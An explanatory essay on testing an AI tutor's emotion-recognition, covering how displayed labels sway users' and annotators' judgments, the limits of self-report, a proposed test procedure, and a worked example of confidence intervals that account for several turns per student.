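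Even random output can seem plausible. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked 12 people to write about emotional events while a "mood meter" moved at random on the screen. The participants thought an algorithm was assessing their writing, and they gave the meter a median accuracy rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Some tested it by typing positive words and still believed it, and one excused an error by writing "I did not give it enough to work with". The study was a small pilot, and the researchers kept adjusting the meter during the first four sessions, but it suggests that a favourable rating from users is weak evidence that a system works.

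Springer and colleagues also describe an earlier system, KnowMe, that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Users could correct its descriptions but hesitated to, even when they disagreed. An unchanged label therefore doesn't always mean the user agrees with it.

Uncertainty seems to make people rely more on feedback. *The Seeking Proxies for Internal States (SPIS) Model of OCD*, a review, describes an experiment in which people received false readings of how relaxed their bodies were. The researchers warned half of them that people often overestimate their ability to relax. The false readings had a larger effect on how relaxed this half felt, although the two halves did not differ on the physical measure of relaxation. A student who can't quite remember how they felt ten minutes ago may rely on a displayed emotion label in the same way.

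Feedback might also change what a person feels. In *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, researchers gave people invented genetic test results. Those told they were prone to stress reported more restlessness immediately afterwards than those told the opposite. If a tutor tells a calm student that they look frustrated, the student may become frustrated. Their next report would then accurately describe a feeling that the label helped to create.

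When someone withdraws a correction, it can be hard to tell whether they were persuaded or remembered what they had meant to express. *Speejis* (2025) tested software that adds emojis to voice messages. One participant objected that the software kept labelling them as sad, and said their voice just drops at the end of sentences. The researchers asked for a demonstration, after which the participant decided that the emojis did match what they had tried to express. They then thought the real problem was the lack of a good emoji for neutral speech.

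### Annotators who see a machine's suggestion

Recent experiments with annotators measured the effect on scores more directly, but they used texts and tables instead of faces, and the annotators were not judging their own feelings.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label the themes in quotes from community conversations. Five people labelled each quote, and the researchers kept the themes that at least three of them chose. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from workers who saw no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The corresponding scores for the open model Llama were 0.44 and 0.79.

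Using several reviewers did not solve the problem, because all five had seen the same suggestions. The suggestions also made the reviewers agree more. Without suggestions, all five agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels, but when the screen highlighted those labels in advance, they agreed on 38%. High agreement between reviewers is therefore poor evidence that the labels are right if the reviewers saw the same output.

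A model's suggestions can also influence experts' labels. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to assign topics to interview transcripts. Each expert labelled one transcript without help and another with suggestions from GPT-4. The model's precision was 44% against the unaided labels and 71% against the assisted ones, and its recall rose from 58% to 80%. The effect seemed to vary between people. One expert's agreement with the model (kappa) rose from 0.29 to 0.84, while another's rose only from 0.60 to 0.62. Each expert's two scores come from different transcripts, so some of the variation may come from the texts.

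The suggestions may have improved the labels by reminding people of themes they had overlooked. Neither study can rule this out, because neither had independent correct answers to compare the labels with. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that human emotion labels contain errors too. It found that GPT-4's suggestions made annotators' work easier and improved the training of emotion models. Suggestions may therefore help produce training data, but a model's agreement with labels it helped produce is still a poor measure of its accuracy.

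In a larger experiment, the correct answers were known because the researchers had planted the errors themselves. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

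Participants therefore left 18% to 69% of the errors unchanged, depending on the type. The 40% in the invented tutoring example falls within this range, although checking a table is very different from remembering a feeling. Participants also rejected correct figures. For one table that required specialist knowledge, only 21% recognised the figure as correct.

Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others, whether the figures were wrong or right, so their overall accuracy was about the same (68% against 66%). A review screen that makes it easier to keep an emotion label than to change it would probably have a similar effect. Participants with a favourable view of AI also missed more errors. People who volunteer to test an AI tutor may share that view and so leave more wrong labels uncorrected. A bonus for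 the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference.

Correcting a system can also make people think it is less accurate. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, compared people who corrected a system in detail with people who only marked its answers right or wrong. Those who made detailed corrections thought the system was less accurate when the task had clear answers, such as locating objects in pictures. The corrections made no difference in a more subjective task, choosing the words that best indicate a text's topic.

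Participants also came to think the system was getting worse at locating objects and better at choosing words, although its accuracy stayed the same. Judging one's own emotion seems closer to choosing words, the subjective task, but nobody has tested this with face labels. A user's overall impression of accuracy can evidently rise or fall when accuracy hasn't changed, so it can't replace a turn-by-turn comparison.

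### Why 85% and 35.4% are both correct

Kaur and colleagues' office study shows that people can accept output that disagrees with reports they made without seeing it. The valence of the strongest detected emotion matched the workers' diaries at 76 of 215 points (35.4%). When the workers reviewed the output the next day, they judged it accurate at 183 of the same 215 points (85%), so they must have accepted at least 107 of the 139 points that did not match their diaries.

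The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them isn't the effect of seeing the labels. The 35.4% compares valence alone, while the 85% comes from interviews about printed charts that also showed typing, mouse use and distance from the screen. A participant could recognise a busy hour from these details and accept the chart even if the emotion label was doubtful.

Some participants also seem to have judged how well the software read their faces rather than their feelings. One, whose yawns appeared as "surprise", said the software was "capturing the right signal, but mislabeling it".

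The charts showed the diary entries, so participants could see where the entries conflicted with the output. Seeing both could have made participants more critical or encouraged them to find an explanation that fitted both. Many had also expected the software to do badly and were pleasantly surprised, which Kaur and colleagues mention as a possible source of bias. To measure the effect of the display, the researchers could have shown some participants charts with altered emotion labels and counted how many of those labels they accepted.

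### Limits of self-report

A blind report avoids the influence of the label, but it can still be inaccurate, partly because it relies on memory. Kaur and colleagues think that people mainly remember the highlights of a period and report those. A report written after a whole tutoring session may therefore describe the moment when the student finally solved the problem and omit the twenty minutes before it.

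Timing matters even when people remember well, because feelings can change quickly. One office worker felt good about a programming task at three o'clock and found it slow and tiring 45 minutes later. The participants also filled in a 20-item mood questionnaire at the start and end of the day. Most of their answers were the same both times, although their diaries recorded ups and downs in between. A single report for a long period can hide the changes that a tutor is supposed to detect.

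People also skip reports. Kaur and colleagues collected 331 diary entries but could compare only 215 with the software, because participants sometimes forgot to write or worked away from their desks. If students skip reports when they are frustrated, the remaining reports will make negative states seem rarer than they are.

The wording of a report can also be interpreted in different ways. The two researchers who coded the office workers' diaries reached a kappa of 0.77, which is good agreement but means they sometimes interpreted the same entry differently. Letting participants mark their own valence on a scale would remove the need for coding.

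People's own reports miss some feelings. Quigley, Lindquist and Barrett point out in *Inducing and Measuring Emotion and Affect* that a person can have a feeling without labelling it or being explicitly aware of it. A student who answers "neutral" may therefore be honest and still be slightly tense.

People sometimes report feelings that never showed on their faces. When the software's output is checked against their reports, these feelings count as errors, even though no camera could have detected them. That is too strict for testing how well the software reads faces, but it is fair for testing a tutor that is supposed to respond to what students feel, because the tutor has still missed the feeling.

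Asking people about their feelings can also change their physical reactions to emotional situations. Kassam and Mendes (2013) found this in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, where they gave people a difficult mathematics task designed to make them angry or ashamed and measured their heart and circulation. A tutor that asks after every message might therefore change the emotions it is meant to measure.

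Corrected labels share these limits, so the limits are not a reason to prefer them. A student who reviews labels after a session also relies on memory and chooses from a fixed list of words, and sees the software's answer as well.

### A procedure for testing a tutor

The following procedure combines the designs so that each covers a weakness of another.

1. Before collecting data, decide which emotions students can report, how to pool them into positive, neutral and negative, and which stretch of video belongs to each report. Include calm, concentration and confusion, even if the software has no such labels.
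2. Choose turns at random and ask for a report as soon as the student sends the message. Collect it before the tutor replies, because an encouraging reply can reveal the label. Ask for a rating of valence as well as a word. Ask some students no questions at all, to check whether the questions change the software's output.
3. After the session, let students review some of the same turns. Show the real label for a random third of them, no label for another third and a randomly chosen label for the rest. Explain the altered labels afterwards, since false feedback can affect how people feel.
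4. Ask trained coders to record the facial movements in a random sample of turns, without seeing the reports or the labels.
5. Score the software against the blind reports. Publish the confusion matrix with the precision and recall of each class, and give the same scores for programs that always answer "negative", "neutral" or "positive".
6. Calculate intervals that allow for several turns from the same person.

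The review in step 3 measures how strongly a label influences students. Suppose we look only at turns that students reported as neutral before seeing any label. When the review screen shows no label, they now call 10% of these turns negative, because they remember them differently or have changed their minds. When the screen shows a randomly chosen "negative" label, they call 38% negative. The label then accounts for the difference of 28 percentage points.

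The comparison has to use randomly chosen labels, which contain no information about the student's face. Students might accept the software's real negative labels more often because those labels may fall mostly on turns in which the student did feel slightly negative.

### An interval for many turns per person

Suppose ten students each receive ten negative labels, and we compare the labels with the students' blind reports. The numbers of correct labels per student are 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1. That makes 55 of the 100 labels correct, so precision is 0.55.

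If we treated the 100 labels as independent, the usual 95% interval would be:

standard error = √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) = 0.050

interval = 0.55 ± 1.96 × 0.050 = 0.45 to 0.65

But the labels are not independent, because the software is nearly always right about some students and nearly always wrong about others. A different group of ten students could therefore produce a very different result. We should treat each student's share of correct labels (1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and so on) as one observation. The standard deviation of these ten shares is 0.354.

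standard error = 0.354 / √10 = 0.112

interval = 0.55 ± 2.26 × 0.112 = 0.30 to 0.80

(The multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because there are only ten students.)

The wider interval can change the conclusion. Suppose 40% of all turns were negative according to the blind reports. A program that always answered "negative" would have a precision of 0.40. The interval calculated without accounting for the students starts at 0.45, which suggests that the software is better than this program. The correct interval includes 0.40, so the test doesn't show that the software is better.

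In practice, students will receive different numbers of negative labels, and researchers can then use a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws ten students at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and calculates the precision using all the turns of each student drawn. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With only ten students this interval tends to be too narrow, so the method works better with larger groups. The share of negative turns is also an estimate, so the computer should calculate the difference between the software and the constant answer in every draw too.

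Adding students narrows the interval much more than lengthening sessions. If 40 students received ten labels each and varied as much as these ten, the interval would shrink to between 0.44 and 0.66, which no longer includes 0.40. Collecting the same 400 labels from the original ten students would give an interval of about 0.31 to 0.79, hardly narrower than before.
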